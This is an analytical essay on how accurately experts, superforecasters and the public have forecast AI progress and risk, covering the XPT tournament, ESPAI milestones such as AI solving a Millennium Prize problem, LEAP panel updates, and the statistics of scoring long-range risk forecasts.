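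Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts outperformed a typical individual by about one standard deviation. These results support trusting experts or superforecasters over the public, and a group's median over one of its members, but they don't favour either group over the other.

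Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecasts may have beaten the first rule, but not the second. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success doesn't show that they are reliable for extreme risks, because someone who predicts every year that there will be no AI catastrophe will be right until the first one happens.

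Extending a trend has also worked for a question about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute projected from AI's rate of improvement that it would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best AI forecaster the Institute had tested, scoring 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In November 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and expected general-purpose models to match them by the end of the year.

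Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
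| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, where lower is better. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did worse than a forecaster who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

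If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four results had the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If the four outcomes could only have happened together or not at all, the results would be only about four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their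 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters were both too low, but by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated the scores. This is a reason to trust machine-learning researchers more than superforecasters about AI progress in the next year or two.

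### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether short-range accuracy could show whose long-range estimates to believe. It divided the XPT's participants into four groups, from least to most accurate on the 38 short-range questions, and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

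Neither sceptics nor worried participants can therefore argue that the better forecasters in the tournament tended to share their view of the danger. But the results don't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15 either way. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes a real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, and the tournament could easily have missed it.

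The overall score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at those may have little to do with judging AI. On the four AI outcomes, the group more worried about AI did better. That makes its risk estimates more credible only to the extent that skill at forecasting AI's progress carries over to forecasting its dangers.

### Checking ESPAI's milestones

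In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if the lab chose not to. A demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the task may have become feasible up to a year earlier.

Solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics had one of the latest forecast dates. Forecasters estimated when AI, given a list of problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". Their combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

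It took less than three. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

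The run seems to have met the exact conditions. OpenAI gave the model a list of problems, and the model solved one. The work cost millions of dollars, but the definition of "feasible" allows for that.

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was made public, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Any such help would have come before the model received the list, so it wouldn't count as further human input on a literal reading of the question.

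The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 wouldn't have met the same condition. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A related ESPAI question asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals. The forecast was an even chance by about 2045. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, which makes it hard to deny that AI routinely proves important theorems. But the question also required AI to come up with the theorems. Answering questions that mathematicians have already posed doesn't show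 that it can, so it is unclear whether AI has met the full condition.

| Task in the 2023 survey | Even chance by | Exact conditions met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing maths problem from a list, with no more human input | 2050 | yes, with Navier–Stokes |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | proving yes, devising unclear |
| Fine-tune an open language model from a one-sentence request | 2028 | very probably |
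| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 | probably |
| Write a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2028 | needs a listening test |

The verdicts on fine-tuning and the website are inferred from what AI can do on similar work. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. An expert can fine-tune a small model in less time than that, but may need longer to build a secure payment site. These forecasts were for 2028, so success by 2026 isn't much of a surprise.

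An early arrival doesn't automatically discredit a forecast, because an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance for every earlier year. ESPAI's forecast for machines that beat people at every task put the 50% date 24 years away and the 10% date four years away. If the curve for unsolved maths problems had the same shape, its 10% date would have been four and a half years away. The researchers would then have given a solution within three years somewhat less than a 10% chance, so they were wrong to expect it later but hadn't ruled it out.

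The 2022 forecasts may have been worse. A commenter on the forum post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* found that researchers had put milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly already reached. The commenter concluded that the researchers had done acceptably on the 2016 questions only by luck. Another possible explanation is that AI is a large field and specialists may not know what systems outside their own area can do, which would account for their missing a milestone already reached.

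### How LEAP's panel has changed its mind

The condition in LEAP's 2025 question to its panel was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since AI only had to help substantially with a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, but Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Both of the 2026 proofs meet LEAP's condition, so a forecast of 81% has a Brier score of about 0.04 and a forecast of 30% has a score of 0.49.

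Superforecasters on the panel later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. One such surprise proves little, but forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should suspect that their estimates are too low.

The panel has begun to adjust its forecasts. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times, so a change in who answered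 can't explain the differences. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If most of the panel ever agrees that AI can outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median superforecaster expects that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters' 2022 record of lagging behind experts on AI may therefore be a poor guide to how the two groups compare now.

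Even the revised forecasts may be too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Mythos. This increase was more than 80% of the rise the median expert had expected over eight months.

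### Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's progress must also have underestimated its risks. But the risk depends on two things:

chance of disaster = chance of powerful AI × chance of disaster if powerful AI exists

A forecaster can be wrong about whether AI will become powerful and still be right about what would happen if it did. An AI winning an Olympiad medal doesn't settle the second question. In the follow-up to the XPT, the sceptics already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If they raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise by a ninth, from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

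The timing of powerful AI matters because arrival in 2035 instead of 2080 would leave less time to prepare and 45 more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. Anyone who shares that view should become more worried as evidence of rapid progress accumulates. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work, and no proof can show that it does.

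Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, called the Riemann proof the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI. But Williams also says the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and imagines AI that can do the hardest mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

People can also expect AI to be more important without fearing it more. Superforecasters raised their expectations of its importance more than experts did, yet 70% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

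### Why the absence of disaster settles so little

Survival would hardly distinguish between the XPT's median forecasts of extinction by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. If humanity avoids it, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%. The ratio is

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03

so survival favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. Someone who began by finding the two forecasts equally credible would end the century giving the superforecasters' forecast 50.7%. It would take about 112 independent questions of this kind, all with the same happy result, to favour the lower forecasts by a factor of 20.

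Survival to 2030 will be even weaker evidence about which group to trust. The groups put the chance of extinction by then at 0.0001% and 0.02%, so survival will favour the group with the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.0002. By contrast, the Olympiad result alone favoured the experts by a factor of 3.7.

### Questions that resolve sooner

This is the argument for intermediate questions, which resolve within a few years and on which the two sides disagree. The XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine (9% against 1%), and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of about 1.09 (99% against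 91%).

Such a question still tests forecasts of progress. Questions about actual harm would be more relevant, but the groups may agree on them. LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave similar chances to a smaller AI disaster by 2050, so the outcome will hardly show which group forecasts better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends looking for early indicators that predict later capabilities, but says that how to extend these methods to distant questions is an open problem. AI forecasters don't remove the difficulty because, as Alexander points out, nobody knows how well their success on ordinary questions carries over to others, such as what would follow if some event occurred.

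### Which questions resolve first

Questions with early answers aren't a random sample of all questions, so judging forecasters by them brings back selection bias. Suppose perfectly calibrated researchers give each of 100 independent milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2050. About ten will arrive by 2026. Someone who looked only at those ten would see that they all came decades before their 50% date, and might conclude that the researchers always underestimate AI. Milestones that arrive later than expected can't correct that impression until after 2050.

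This is a reason to be cautious about the Navier–Stokes example, which is one of 39 tasks and attracted attention because it came so early. The same survey gave an even chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, and nobody can yet say whether that date is too early.

The XPT's Olympiad question has a similar problem. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won. A failure by then wouldn't have counted against anyone's forecast. Without this question, the average probabilities for the AI outcomes rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the conclusion that both groups underestimated progress doesn't depend on it.

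Organisers of forecasting tournaments also prefer questions with clear answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* argues that such neat questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. For example, an AI's test score is easy to record, but people could argue for years about whether humanity had lost control of AI. Forecasts that are accurate on average may also be wrong where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

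A forecasting record can look good or bad depending on which questions are counted. Someone described the AI forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, as "near chance" on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus replied that this was true only of a small subset, unless one considers a Brier score of 0.207 no better than a coin flip. A calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 29% or a 71% chance would earn about the same score, which is slightly better than guessing.

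A fairer test would fix a date in advance and score every forecast on that date, including those for events that haven't happened. ESPAI's data would allow this because Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's three answers about a task into a curve that gives a probability for every year. Anyone could use these curves to find how likely the researchers thought it was that AI could do each of the 39 tasks by the end of 2026, have judges decide which tasks AI can do, and calculate a Brier score for all of them. The researchers would lose points for the maths problem and gain some for every task they rightly expected to take longer.
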